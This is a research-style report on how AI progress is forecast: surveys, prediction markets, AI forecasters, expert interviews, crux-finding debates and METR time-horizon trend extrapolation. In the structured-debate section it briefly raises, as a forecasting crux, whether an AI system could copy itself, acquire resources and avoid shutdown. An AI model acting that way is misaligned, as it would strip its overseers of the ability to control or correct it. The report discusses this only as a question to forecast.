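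The spring 2026 survey asked about time horizons. A model's time horizon is the length of task it can complete at a given success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. When the survey opened on 20 April, the record at an 80% success rate was 1.5 hours. For the end of 2026, the median expert predicted 3.4 hours, the median superforecaster 3.5 and the median member of the public 3. On 8 May the research organisation METR published a result of 3 hours 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model.

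That result hadn't yet passed the experts' median forecast of 3 hours 24 minutes, but it already accounted for more than four-fifths of the growth they expected for the year, with over seven months to go. Growth from 1.5 to 3.4 hours between April and December implies a doubling about every seven months, so a panellist who expected faster doubling should have given a much higher figure.

In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026), Benjamin Todd, a writer on AI who sits on the panel, compares several sets of forecasts with what happened. He finds that superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, followed by AI experts. LEAP's median expert expected AI to score 75% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by 2030, and Todd puts the best score in September 2026 at 94%. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic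 to have a combined annualised revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but the two companies had passed $100 billion by July. Company leaders slightly overestimated progress, and in Todd's judgement their six-month predictions tended to come true in six to 18 months. Todd chose the comparisons after the fact, and the leaders' remarks were mostly less precise than LEAP's questions, so the ranking deserves less confidence than the individual results.

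A different group did better. At the turn of 2025, the AI Digest, a website about AI progress, asked its readers to forecast the year ahead, and 421 people answered. Half of them expected HLMI by 2030, so they were unusually confident of rapid progress. Epoch AI reports how their median forecasts turned out:

| Measure at the end of 2025 | Starting value | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
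| RE-Bench (machine-learning research tasks; 1 = human expert) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| FrontierMath | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (security competition tasks) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software faults) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
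| Americans naming computers or technology as the country's main problem | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.625% |

The FrontierMath forecast is less impressive than it looks, because OpenAI's o3 model soon raised the score from 2% to 24%, and anyone who knew that had less of the increase left to predict. Elsewhere in the table, forecasters overestimated performance on SWE-bench Verified, greatly overestimated public concern, and underestimated cybersecurity skills. Their revenue forecast was off by a factor of almost two.

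The forecasters also gave only a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its own risk rating for chemical, biological and nuclear weapons from medium to high during 2025, which it did. Many of them had doubted that models could give meaningful help to people without expertise. A similar question about persuasion never resolved, because OpenAI deleted the category from its framework. Policy analysts often want to tie a question to a company's published risk level, but the company can change or drop the scale before the question resolves.

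### Metaculus and the betting markets

Metaculus is a website where anyone can make forecasts and update them as often as they like. The site combines the forecasts into a community estimate, and its long-running question about the first general AI system has produced one of the most quoted dates in the field.

The date has not moved steadily in one direction. TechBullion's *AGI Predictions Have Compressed from 2060 to 2033 in Six Years* (2026) puts the 2020 median about 50 years away. By about the first half of 2025, to judge by the models it mentions, a summary on Longterm Wiki gave mid-2030, with the middle half of the distribution running from 2026 to 2039. Then the date moved later. In early 2026 the community gave a 25% chance by 2029 and 50% by 2033, according to TechBullion, and Metaculus's own list of questions showed October 2032 in late July. TechBullion describes the fall since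 2020 as accelerating, but these figures show a reversal of two or three years in 2025 and early 2026. (The article also misdates the 2023 AI Impacts result by seven years, so its 2020 figure is best treated as approximate.)

The resolution rules may explain why the date moved later while AI was beating so many forecasts. A single system has to pass a Turing test (in which judges try to tell it from a person), show robotic skills, and score highly on both MMLU and a programming benchmark called APPS. The question resolves only when a system has met all of these conditions. If forecasters expect AI to meet the language and programming conditions by 2028 and the robotics condition by 2033, a breakthrough that brings the first group forward to 2027 doesn't change their answer, but a disappointing year in robotics delays it. The date also depends on somebody organising the Turing test. Metaculus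 has a separate question on "weakly general" AI with easier rules, and in July 2026 its median was August 2028, four years earlier than the median for the stricter question. An official worried about automated hacking would learn little from either date, since neither set of rules tests for it.

Prediction markets add a financial penalty for careless guesses. They handle short-term questions fairly well and long-term ones badly. Suppose a contract pays $1 if AGI exists by 2040, and everyone agrees the chance is 50%. If savers can earn 4% a year elsewhere, a buyer in 2026 should pay only about 29 cents, because $0.50 / 1.04^{14} \approx 0.29$. Unless the market pays interest, the price would look like a 29% forecast. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* adds that markets cover only a small range of popular questions and that traders exploit loopholes in how questions resolve. In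 January 2026, traders on Kalshi gave OpenAI a 40% chance of achieving AGI by 2030, while Polymarket's price for AGI by 2027 was 9%. The different deadlines could explain much of the gap, and different definitions some of the rest.

Crowds on these sites are well calibrated in general. EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026) reports on an analysis of about a million resolved questions from four platforms, in which events happened about as often as the stated probabilities implied. The researchers also found consistent errors in some very important areas, so a crowd with an excellent overall record can still be unreliable on the subject an agency cares about.

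### AI systems as forecasters

Hiring a team of superforecasters costs thousands of dollars and takes weeks, so cheap automated forecasts would change what a small policy office could do. An AI forecaster is usually an ordinary language model inside a program that guides it through a long research process. In Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, the blog's author asked a system from the company FutureSearch how likely it was that the rate of colds in the United States would halve by 2040. Within two minutes, the system had started three subagents and read 16 websites. After five minutes, it gave a probability of 7%, on the grounds that the biology, the funding, public uptake and the measurement of colds would all have to go right.

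AI systems have quickly become more accurate forecasters. The Forecasting Research Institute maintains ForecastBench, a benchmark of questions whose answers nobody knows yet. The institute's posts (2025) give GPT-4, released in 2023, a Brier score of 0.131. *AI forecasting in 2026* reports that by October 2025 the best model, GPT-4.5, had improved to 0.101, compared with 0.081 for superforecasters. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), from the newsletter Telling the Future, reports that in July 2026 the institute could no longer find a statistically significant difference between AI agents and skilled humans. The newsletter's writer works with an AI forecasting company, but he is careful about the limits of the evidence and compares tournament placings to exhibition matches.

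Metaculus runs a stricter contest in which a team of the ten best bots faces ten professional forecasters on the same questions. In February, Metaculus (2026) projected that AI would overtake the professionals by mid-2027. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports the bots' average score relative to the professionals, where zero means a tie. It was −20.03 in the second quarter of 2025, −1.25 in spring 2026 and −0.26 in summer 2026. The summer gap is far too small to distinguish from luck, though this doesn't prove that the two teams are equal. Four of the ten professionals still beat every individual bot. A team of all 274 bots did worse than the team of ten, scoring −12.08.

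AI forecasters, like human ones, seem to be weak at forecasting AI itself. In summer 2026, top human and AI forecasters gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize Problem that year, according to Astral Codex Ten. In September OpenAI announced a solution to one of them. Mathematicians haven't yet validated it, which could take years, but if it is correct, those forecasts will score 0.90, as in the worked example above. Researchers at the Forecasting Research Institute told the blog's author that instructing a model to assume rapid progress doesn't fix the problem, because the model then raises every AI-related estimate without working out the consequences.

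Policy questions are also harder than the ones the bots have done well on. A ministry that wants to know how a licensing rule would change the chance of an accident needs one forecast with the rule and another without it. About a year before Astral Codex Ten's post, the institute tested AI systems on conditional questions of this kind, and they did significantly worse than on ordinary questions. Nobody has yet measured how far newer systems have closed the gap.

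### From short questions to long ones

The persuasion tournament offers no evidence that the people who best forecast next year's benchmarks can also be trusted about 2050. Its participants' accuracy on the 38 resolved questions had almost no correlation with their estimates of long-term risks to humanity. In the AI Digest survey, accuracy likewise had no clear link to people's dates for HLMI.

These tests are weak. Few of the 38 questions concerned AI, and the most and least accurate groups of tournament participants differed by only 0.18 standard deviations, so there was little variation in skill to correlate with anything else. A person could also predict benchmark scores perfectly and still expect AGI to take decades because she thinks benchmarks leave out most of what matters.

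Astral Codex Ten offers two explanations for forecasters' repeated misses on AI. Capabilities tend to advance together, so the years from 2022 to 2026 may amount to a single large surprise, after which the usual methods should work again. Or AI may be a field where starting from historical averages, which is normally reliable, works less well than reasoning from a big idea, such as the steady gains from scaling (giving models more compute and data). If the first explanation is right, forecasters should err in both directions over the next few years. The record so far tends to support the second for mathematics and revenue, but not for SWE-bench Verified.

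LEAP should eventually provide a better test, because the same people answer its short-term and long-term questions and it has begun to repeat earlier ones. The persuasion tournament's next batch of questions resolves in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. In 2022 the superforecasters gave that a 1% chance and the domain experts 9%, though only five domain experts answered.

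## Interviews and structured debates that expose assumptions

The dates experts forecast don't explain why they disagree. *Why do scientists disagree?* lists several possible causes of expert disputes, including incompetence, bias, different choices of method and uncertainty about the world, and more than one may apply. How an official should respond depends on the cause. She can discount a biased expert, but if two competent experts disagree because the evidence is thin, she has to prepare for either being right. To find out the cause, somebody has to ask the experts for their reasons.

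### Cremer's interviews

In 2019 and early 2020, Carla Zoe Cremer interviewed 25 experts about the limits of deep learning. This is the method behind today's AI models, in which engineers train many-layered neural networks on large amounts of data. She asked the experts what stood between deep learning and HLMI, but not when they expected HLMI to arrive. She defined HLMI as one or more systems that together perform like average adults on tests of the cognitive abilities needed for economically relevant tasks. This definition is easier to meet than the AI Impacts one, and it ignores cost.

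Eight of the experts worked on machine learning and seven in computer science more broadly. The other ten were philosophers, psychologists, mathematicians, neuroscientists and an engineer. Surveys of conference authors leave out most people in these other fields, even though a psychologist who studies how children form concepts may know more about intelligence than someone who tunes image classifiers.

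The interviews were semi-structured and lasted 30 to 60 minutes. Cremer had a list of core questions but let people explain themselves freely. She asked, for example, what deep learning would never be able to do, and why nobody could yet automate the discussion section of a scientific paper. She fitted the questions to the person, so she didn't ask philosophers about technical attacks on neural networks.

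The experts named 40 limitations in total. Cremer kept their wording, even where two people had probably described the same problem. In *Artificial Canaries*, Cremer and Whittlestone (2021) later reworded many of the limitations as abilities a system would need, to use in building a map of milestones. Some of these abilities are fairly concrete, such as constructing grammatical sentences or learning from small amounts of data. Others, such as common sense and conscious perception, are so broad that it's hard to say what would count as having them.

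Cremer then sorted the experts' arguments into more optimistic and more pessimistic ones. She counted a theme as an origin of disagreement if some experts used it as a reason for optimism and others as a reason for pessimism. Abstraction qualified because optimists argued that neural networks form abstract ideas and so have great potential, while pessimists argued that they don't and so have limits. Both sides accepted that abstraction matters, so an experiment on it could in principle change either side's view.

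This is a sensible rule, but it misses any considerations that only one side has thought of. These could be the most useful to find, since telling the other side about them might change some minds.

The camps also differed in general outlook. Optimists stressed how much researchers had gained by adding data and compute, and thought it plausible that all the basic insights already existed. One expected existing techniques to work given "evolutionary amounts of compute". Pessimists thought essential insights were missing. They often reasoned from what they knew of animal intelligence, and suspected deep learning's easy successes would soon run out. Each camp believed its own view took better account of uncertainty. One optimist complained that anyone who gives HLMI a 0.1% chance within ten years must be more than 99% sure that many plausible accounts of AI progress are wrong.

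### Five origins of disagreement

Cremer's rule produced five origins, each of which she put as a question.

She asked whether current networks form **abstract representations** effectively. A network that has seen red cubes and blue balls should recognise a blue cube at once if it represents colour and shape separately, but it may fail if it has only learned two kinds of picture. Pessimists thought that networks lacked such separable representations and therefore needed disproportionately more data for each new feature. Marcus (2018) made a similar case in *Deep Learning: A Critical Appraisal*, shortly before the interviews, and repeated his earlier conjecture that these techniques would struggle with ideas like "sibling". Optimists pointed out that networks had succeeded precisely because they learned useful representations without humans supplying the concepts.

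The two sides drew different conclusions about **generalisation** from the same results. Optimists were impressed that trained networks do well on test data not used in training. But test data usually come from the same source as the training data. A network trained on one hospital's X-rays may read new ones from that hospital correctly but do badly on those from another hospital's machine. Pessimists counted generalising among the skills that deep learning still lacked.

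Cremer's question about **explanatory models** was whether a system needs a compact model of what causes what, whether deep learning can build one, and whether doing so is feasible. Hospital records might show that patients on a certain drug die more often. The drug may be killing them, or doctors may be giving it to the sickest patients, and the death rate alone doesn't show which. *Deep learning - deeper flaws?* (2018) summarises the computer scientist Judea Pearl's argument that human-level reasoning requires explicit causal models, which can handle problems like this one that the machine-learning methods of the time could not. When told that deep learning lacked an ability, optimists could reply that it would acquire the ability or that intelligence didn't require it. These replies need separate tests, because a system that scores well without any causal model supports the second and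 refutes the first.

The **emergence of planning** concerns whether networks will learn long-term, hierarchical planning if their training environment is complex enough. Hierarchical planning means breaking a task such as organising a conference into smaller ones, such as booking a hall and inviting speakers, and then breaking those down further. Optimists expected that skills such as planning might appear as developers scaled up existing methods, while pessimists rarely believed that more data and compute would be enough. Behaviour alone may not settle the question, since a system can appear to plan while following rules of thumb that happen to work. Cremer therefore suggested developing tests to distinguish the two.

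The last origin was **intervention**, the question of whether deep learning will support, and require, learning by acting in a complex, real environment. A child learns about glass partly by dropping it. If AI systems also have to learn this way, progress will depend on how fast robots and experiments can run, but if text, video and simulations contain enough information, it can go as fast as computers allow. This question probably affects forecasts more than the other four, because it determines how quickly developers could fix the remaining problems.

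The study can't show how common these views were, because Cremer chose people for the variety of their arguments and preferred those who lived nearby or already knew the idea of HLMI. Most were in London, Oxford, Cambridge or the San Francisco Bay Area, and 23 of the 25 were white men. Cremer did the interviewing and coding herself, so nobody knows whether a second coder would have found the same five origins. She calls her list subjective and incomplete. She also noticed that experts might be using words such as "abstraction" and "generalisation" in different senses, so some of their apparent disagreement about neural networks may be about terminology.

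### What happened to the limitations

OpenAI released GPT-3, the language model that made scaling famous, within months of the last interview, and several of the limitations experts had named did not last long after that. Any current chatbot can handle two of them, grammar and reading comprehension. Another was mathematical reasoning, including finding proofs, which is difficult to call a limitation after DeepSeek's near-perfect Putnam score and the gold-medal result at the 2025 Mathematical Olympiad. The interviewees had described the technology at the time, and many of them thought these problems could be solved, so their lists weren't wrong. But anyone who took the limitations as evidence that HLMI was remote should have revised that view.

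This record probably makes the optimists look somewhat better than it should. Developers work hardest on what a benchmark can measure, so limitations with a clear test tend to be overcome first. There is no agreed test for common sense, so progress on grammar is weaker evidence than it seems against a pessimist who cares mainly about common sense. She should still be able to name a result that would change her mind, because otherwise her position can't be tested.

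Generalisation lies somewhere in between. *Ten Hard Problems in Artificial Intelligence We Must Get Right* (2024) still listed Cremer's questions about generalisation and intervention as open. The best-known attempt to measure generalisation is ARC-AGI, a series of puzzles that the AI researcher François Chollet began in 2019. In the first two versions, a solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns one grid into the other, and applies it to a new grid. The puzzles need almost no outside knowledge, so training on large amounts of internet text should help little.

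For five years, scores on the first version seemed to support the pessimists. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026) reports that they stayed below 20% until 2024. That year's competition offered $600,000 for beating 85% and drew more than 1,430 teams, but the best score was 55.5%. By July 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 had reached 97.5%, according to *Claude Opus 5* (2026) from the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the tests.

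The second version requires solvers to combine several rules, and the winner of the 2025 competition scored only 24%, under limits on computing resources. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* notes that every kind of AI system did two and a half to three times worse on it than on the first version, and concludes that AI has "fundamental limitations in compositional generalization", the ability to combine familiar rules in unfamiliar ways. That conclusion goes further than the evidence, because lower scores show that the new test is harder, but only later results can show whether the limitation is fundamental. People could have drawn the same conclusion from scores on the first version in 2023.

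In March 2026 the foundation released a third version made up of small interactive games without instructions. A player has to find out what the moves do, what the goal is and how to reach it. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) lists exploration, planning, memory and working out goals among the abilities that the new format adds. This comes close to testing several of Cremer's origins at once. The player learns by acting, but in a toy world rather than the complex, real environment that Cremer's question about intervention concerned.

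The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reported that people could solve every game in the benchmark, while the best AI systems scored below 1%. Claude Opus 5 reached 30.2% in July. On one day in September, the foundation published two scores for GPT-6 Astra, 62.7% and 99.9%, in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026).

The two scores come from different harnesses, the software that passes a model information, keeps its notes and carries out its moves. The foundation got the lower score with its standard harness, which doesn't favour any company and which it treats as the fair basis for comparing models. It got the higher score with a harness that had features OpenAI had designed for managing the model's context, the material the model can refer to while it works. Both scores also depend on how the number of actions Astra took compares with the number people needed, so neither is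 simply the share of games it solved.

OpenAI announced that Astra "saturates" the benchmark. An optimist can defend this by saying that customers use a model together with its tools, and that nobody would test an accountant without a notepad. A sceptic can answer that 62.7% is the only like-for-like figure. The Next Web took the sceptic's side in *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* (2026). The sceptic can add that Cremer listed "flexible memory" as a limitation, and that engineers seem to have supplied some of it from outside the model. The ARC Prize Foundation says it isn't claiming Astra is AGI.

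Which score to use depends on the question. A security agency should use the higher one, because it wants to know what a well-equipped system can do. The lower one is better evidence of how well the model generalises by itself. On either score, the pessimists' case weakened considerably in six months. Anyone who took the March results as proof that deep learning can't cope with unfamiliar situations should count 62.7% as almost as strong a challenge to that view as 99.9%.

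They may still doubt that skill at unfamiliar games carries over to unfamiliar work. The sceptical essay *Why are deep learning technologists so overconfident?* identifies a hidden assumption here, that all learning problems are alike and can be solved by the same method given enough examples. It mainly contrasts perception, such as recognising objects, with predicting social outcomes, such as who will commit a crime, and argues that the field's record of proving sceptics wrong about perception is little evidence about social prediction. That seems right about crime, where much of the needed information may not exist in any dataset. The argument is weaker for software or mathematics, where a computer can check many of the answers.

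In *Learning Abstractions*, Manyika (2026) interviews Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on deep learning, about the limitations he still sees in today's mainstream approaches despite their benchmark gains.

### Agreeing on the facts and wanting different things

Brundage's two elicitations in 2017 covered two topics that Cremer left out, the misuse of AI and what experts want to happen. In February, Brundage and Shahar Avin of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk brought together about three dozen specialists in fields such as cybersecurity, counterterrorism and machine learning. On the first day the participants gave talks and discussed in small groups which misuses to worry about. On the second day they discussed prevention, and the organisers asked everyone which measures would be useful and which feasible. The group was almost unanimous about some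 measures and deeply divided over others. Dozens of outside experts then commented on drafts of the report, which appeared a year after the workshop.

The participants disagreed surprisingly little about whether particular misuses were plausible within five years. Brundage cautions that they might all have been overconfident, because recent successes had encouraged a feeling that almost anything could happen in a few years. The group anticipated fake media in general, and the report warned about machine-written text, which became a live issue when OpenAI announced GPT-2 in February 2019. But the participants didn't consider that people would use face-swapping to make pornography of former partners, which soon happened.

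The June elicitation was a 37-question survey attached to a scenario workshop, and only nine people answered it both before and after the workshop. Their average date for broadly human-level AI was 2048. Eight described the AI research community as mostly open about its work, and one described it as completely open. When asked how open it should be in future, two chose completely open, one mostly open, two an even mixture and four mostly closed.

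Brundage suggests that AI experts broadly agree about present norms and disagree about what they want and expect. With nine respondents this can only be a hypothesis, and they also disagreed about the present. When he asked how concentrated AI capabilities were at the time, five said highly concentrated, three said evenly mixed and one said mostly distributed. The distinction is still useful, because better forecasts will help two advisers who disagree about a licensing rule only if they disagree about the forecasts.

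### Searching for cruxes

Once people have given their reasons, they can look for a crux, a question whose answer would change somebody's forecast. Good interviewers do this informally. In Asterisk's *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra describes an agent that is reliable enough to do the shopping or plan a wedding but still too slow and expensive to sell. She asks her more sceptical counterpart whether seeing one would change his view. The question separates doubt that engineers can make agents reliable at all from doubt that they can do it cheaply. Epoch AI recorded two of its own researchers tracing why their dates for major milestones differ by factors of two or three. They discuss whether AI will transform the economy mainly by doing brilliant research or by automating ordinary work. Somebody who believes the former can expect rapid change from a few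 systems in a few laboratories, while the latter requires AI to master many practical skills.

Cremer proposed a more formal version, in which pessimists set tasks that would make them more optimistic if solved, and optimists try to solve them. This is a form of adversarial collaboration, where people who disagree design and carry out a study together.

The Forecasting Research Institute ran a structured debate in 2023 and published it as *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024). The debate was about the danger from AI rather than when capabilities will arrive, so it is only indirect evidence about capability forecasting. The institute recruited 11 AI experts who were worried about the technology and 11 sceptics, most of them superforecasters. Over eight weeks, the two groups read each other's arguments, discussed them and made forecasts. They also proposed questions that would resolve by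 2030 and estimated how each answer would change their view of the long-term risk.

Neither group changed its forecast much. The worried group's median probability that AI would cause human extinction or an unrecoverable collapse by 2100 fell from 25% to 20%, and the sceptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. One of the best cruxes was whether independent evaluators would find, before 2030, that an AI system could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown. The institute expected the answer to close only about 5% of the gap, or one percentage point out of 20.

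Part of the reason is arithmetic. If a forecaster gives a catastrophe probability $P(E)$ and gives the crux probability $c$ of coming out "yes", her numbers have to satisfy

$$P(E) = c\,P(E \mid \text{yes}) + (1-c)\,P(E \mid \text{no}).$$

Her probability after a "yes" can therefore be at most $P(E)/c$. Suppose a sceptic at 0.12% gives the crux a 10% chance. Even if she thinks catastrophe is impossible without it, a "yes" can only raise her probability to 1.2%, still far from 20%. To move further, she would need to see something she considers very unlikely, which would make a poor near-term test because it will probably not happen.

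The two groups were much closer on the broader question of whether AI would severely harm humanity within the next thousand years, through extinction, a large fall in population or very low wellbeing. The sceptics gave a median probability of 30% and the worried group 40%. The sceptics thought a catastrophe this century was very unlikely but saw a substantial risk over the longer period, so some of the apparent dispute about whether AI was dangerous was about how soon the harm would come.

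*When AI Builds AI* (2026) describes a similar obstacle at a workshop run by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), which published the report. Participants discussed a question closer to capability forecasting, namely what will happen as AI systems take over more of AI research. Some expected progress to accelerate sharply, while others expected bottlenecks to slow it. The two sides made different assumptions about how research works, and new data might not settle the disagreement, because each side could interpret the same data to support its own view. For instance, if AI wrote most of a company's code and progress stayed steady, one person could conclude that code had never been the bottleneck and another that the acceleration hadn't started yet.

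Searching for cruxes is still worthwhile. Questions about the next two or three years leave less room for such reinterpretation than questions about the end of the century, and participants can agree beforehand on what each result would mean.

### A worked example

Ines and Tom are hypothetical analysts in the same ministry. Ines thinks there is a 75% chance that AI will complete month-long software projects by the end of 2028, while Tom puts the chance at 20%.

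They start by defining the event, and discover that Tom had been imagining a system reliable enough to leave unsupervised, while Ines meant one that succeeds about half the time. They settle on a 50% success rate on projects that take a skilled engineer about 160 hours, with no human doing any of the work. Tom raises his estimate to 35%, and Ines, who hadn't thought about the ban on human help, lowers hers to 70%. Agreeing on a definition has closed more than a third of the gap between them, though neither has learned anything new about AI.

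Next they exchange reasons. Ines relies on the steady growth in the length of the tasks that AI systems complete in tests. Tom accepts the measurements, but says that test tasks are tidy, with clear instructions and an automatic check at the end. On real projects the client is vague, the old code is badly documented and the requirements change halfway through. Ines has been assuming, without realising it, that skill on tidy tasks carries over to messy ones.

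She first proposes waiting to see whether the measured trend continues through 2027. Tom says that this would move him from 35% to perhaps 36%, since he expects it to continue anyway. It isn't a crux for him. She then asks what he would think if an AI system could complete messy projects of about a week by the end of 2027. He says that would change his mind, and they write down their numbers:

| | Chance that AI passes the one-week test | Forecast for 2028 if it passes | Forecast for 2028 if it fails | Forecast now |
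|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ines | 75% | 85% | 25% | 70% |
| Tom | 30% | 70% | 20% | 35% |

The last column follows from the other three by the formula above. For Tom, $0.30 \times 0.70 + 0.70 \times 0.20 = 0.35$. If either row hadn't added up, somebody would have had to revise a number. The analysts are now 35 points apart, but they will be only 15 points apart if AI passes the test and 5 if it fails. Most of their disagreement about 2028 is really a disagreement about what will happen in 2027. (The numbers are chosen to make this one work. As the risk project found, many proposed cruxes do much less.)

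They still have to write the test. Ines and Tom ask several firms for 20 unpublished projects, each of which took an engineer 30 to 50 hours. The AI system receives the documents as they stood on the first day, including the vague ones. It can question a person playing the client, who may reveal only what the real client said at the time. Two engineers then decide whether they would accept the work, without knowing whether a human or a machine did it. After seeing the two ARC-AGI-3 scores, Tom wants to ban special harnesses. They agree to allow any harness that the developer sells to ordinary customers, because the ministry cares about what people could use.

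Ines suggests that 10 successes out of 20 should count as a pass. Tom works out that a system with a true success rate of 40% would reach 10 by luck about a quarter of the time. They decide that 13 or more is a pass, 7 or fewer is a failure, and anything in between means running another 20 projects.

If the system passes, they will still be 15 points apart, and Tom can already explain the gap. An engineer on a month-long project has to remember in the fourth week why she rejected an idea in the first, and a one-week project hardly tests that.

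## Extrapolating measured trends

Ines, the more optimistic of those two analysts, extrapolated a measured trend. Forecasters who use this method measure something repeatedly, fit a line to the results and extend it past the last point. Anyone can check the arithmetic, and the method doesn't require asking experts for a date. But the measurement may leave out what matters, and the trend may not continue at the same rate.

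The trend she had in mind is METR's time horizon, the length of task a model completes at a given success rate. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* describes how often engineers and businesspeople repost the chart, usually to suggest that AI may soon replace much of the world's office work, which is a much stronger claim than METR makes.

### How METR measures a time horizon

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) uses 170 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. One task, identifying which of four files is a shell script, takes a person about three seconds. Another, making a program for testing financial trades run about 30 times faster, takes eight hours.

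They then timed professionals, who had about five years' experience on average, on more than 800 attempts at the tasks, which took 2,529 hours in total. A task's length is the geometric mean of the successful attempts' times, an average that one very slow person doesn't distort much. For 21 tasks the researchers had no human times and estimated the length themselves.

Next, they ran each AI model on every task about eight times, with software that let it use tools. They marked each attempt as a success or failure. For tasks with a continuous score, they set the pass mark at human performance.

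Models succeed less often on tasks that take people longer, so the researchers fitted a falling curve to each model's results:

$$p = \sigma\big(\beta(\ln h - \ln t)\big)$$

Here $p$ is the chance of success on a task of length $t$, $\beta$ sets how steeply that chance falls as tasks get longer, and $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. When $t = h$, the bracket is zero and $\sigma(0) = 0.5$, so $h$ is the 50% time horizon. The same curve gives the horizon for any other success rate. For Claude Mythos Preview, METR reported time horizons of at least 16 hours at 50% success and 3.1 hours at 80%. If the 50% horizon were exactly 16 hours, $\beta$ would be about 0.84, and each doubling of task length would cut the odds of success by a little under half.

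Finally, they plotted the logarithm of each model's horizon against its release date. The horizon was two seconds for GPT-2, released in 2019, and 110 minutes for o3, released in April 2025. On the best-fitting straight line, the horizon doubled every 207 days, or about seven months, with a 95% range of 166 to 240 days.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that a 16-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people, though it is often misread as how long the model works. Agents usually finish much faster than people. The even chance of success is an average across tasks of that length, and the chance on each task can be higher or lower. On tasks close to its horizon, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

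The human times also come from people who were new to the project. On a small set of METR's own programming jobs, Kwa and colleagues found that outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained the code. A task that takes a contractor 16 hours may therefore take a maintainer one to three hours.

### Three doubling times

METR has since enlarged the set of tasks. This is how the record has grown at a 50% success rate:

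| Model | Date | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 2019 | 2 seconds |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | March 2026 (tested) | at least 16 hours |

The GPT-2 figure comes from the original tasks. The next four come from METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026). In March, METR made a correction that lowered recent values by up to 20%.

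*Time Horizon 1.1* gives a doubling time of 196 days for all models since 2019, 131 days for those since 2023, and 89 days for those since 2024. The figures of seven, four and three months that people quote therefore come largely from the same chart, with the trend line starting in different years. The UK AI Security Institute separately calculated a doubling time of 4.2 months for METR's 80% horizon in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (2026). Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) attributes the four-month figure to the original chart, but that chart gave seven months.

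A trend that starts in a recent year reflects the methods developers use now, but it is based on few models. Kwa and colleagues had little confidence in their 2024–2025 trend because it included only seven frontier models.

The choice of doubling time changes forecasts substantially even within a single year. In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra forecast the longest time horizon any model would reach by the end of the year, starting from Opus 4.5's five hours. A seven-month doubling time implied a little under 20 hours. She raised that to 24 in case the recent acceleration was real, with a 20th percentile of 15 hours and an 80th of 40. METR then measured Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, and by March she considered her forecast much too conservative (Cotra, 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*). Starting from the same five hours, a four-month doubling time would have given about 50 hours by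 December, and an 89-day doubling time would have given more than 110.

*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) carried the uncertainty in human task times through the whole calculation and found the slope more robust than the individual horizons. Doubling times changed by less than 10% in every version, but a systematic error as large as the spread between people would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The slope could still be biased if METR gave its hardest tasks to its best people, because those tasks would then look shorter than they are. The data needed to check this aren't public.

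Equal steps on the time-horizon scale may also not be equally difficult. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of the time humans take. Between about 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks were hardly any more difficult for AI. Raising a model's time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. The best models passed through the easier range in 2023 and 2024, so some of their apparent progress in those years was probably an artefact of the scale.

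### From a doubling time to a date

If a horizon $H$ doubles every $d$ months, it reaches $H \times 2^{m/d}$ after $m$ months. Setting this equal to a target and solving for $m$ gives

$$m = d \times \log_2\left(\frac{H_{\text{target}}}{H_{\text{now}}}\right).$$

Kwa and colleagues chose a target of 167 hours, about a month of full-time work. They reasoned that a new employee starts to be useful after roughly that long, so an AI system with such a horizon might be able to pick up the background to a job as a person does. From 16 hours the target is $\log_2(167/16) \approx 3.4$ doublings away, and from 3.1 hours it is 5.7. Counting from spring 2026, the waiting times in months are:

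| Starting horizon | Doubling every 89 days | Every 4 months | Every 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 hours, at 50% success | 10 | 14 | 24 |
| 3.1 hours, at 80% success | 17 | 23 | 40 |

The dates range from early 2027 to the second half of 2029, though all of them extend the same trend. Requiring 80% success instead of 50% delays the date by nine months if the doubling time is four months, and by 16 months if it is seven. A date quoted from this trend without a success rate is incomplete, because the success rate is about as important as the doubling time.

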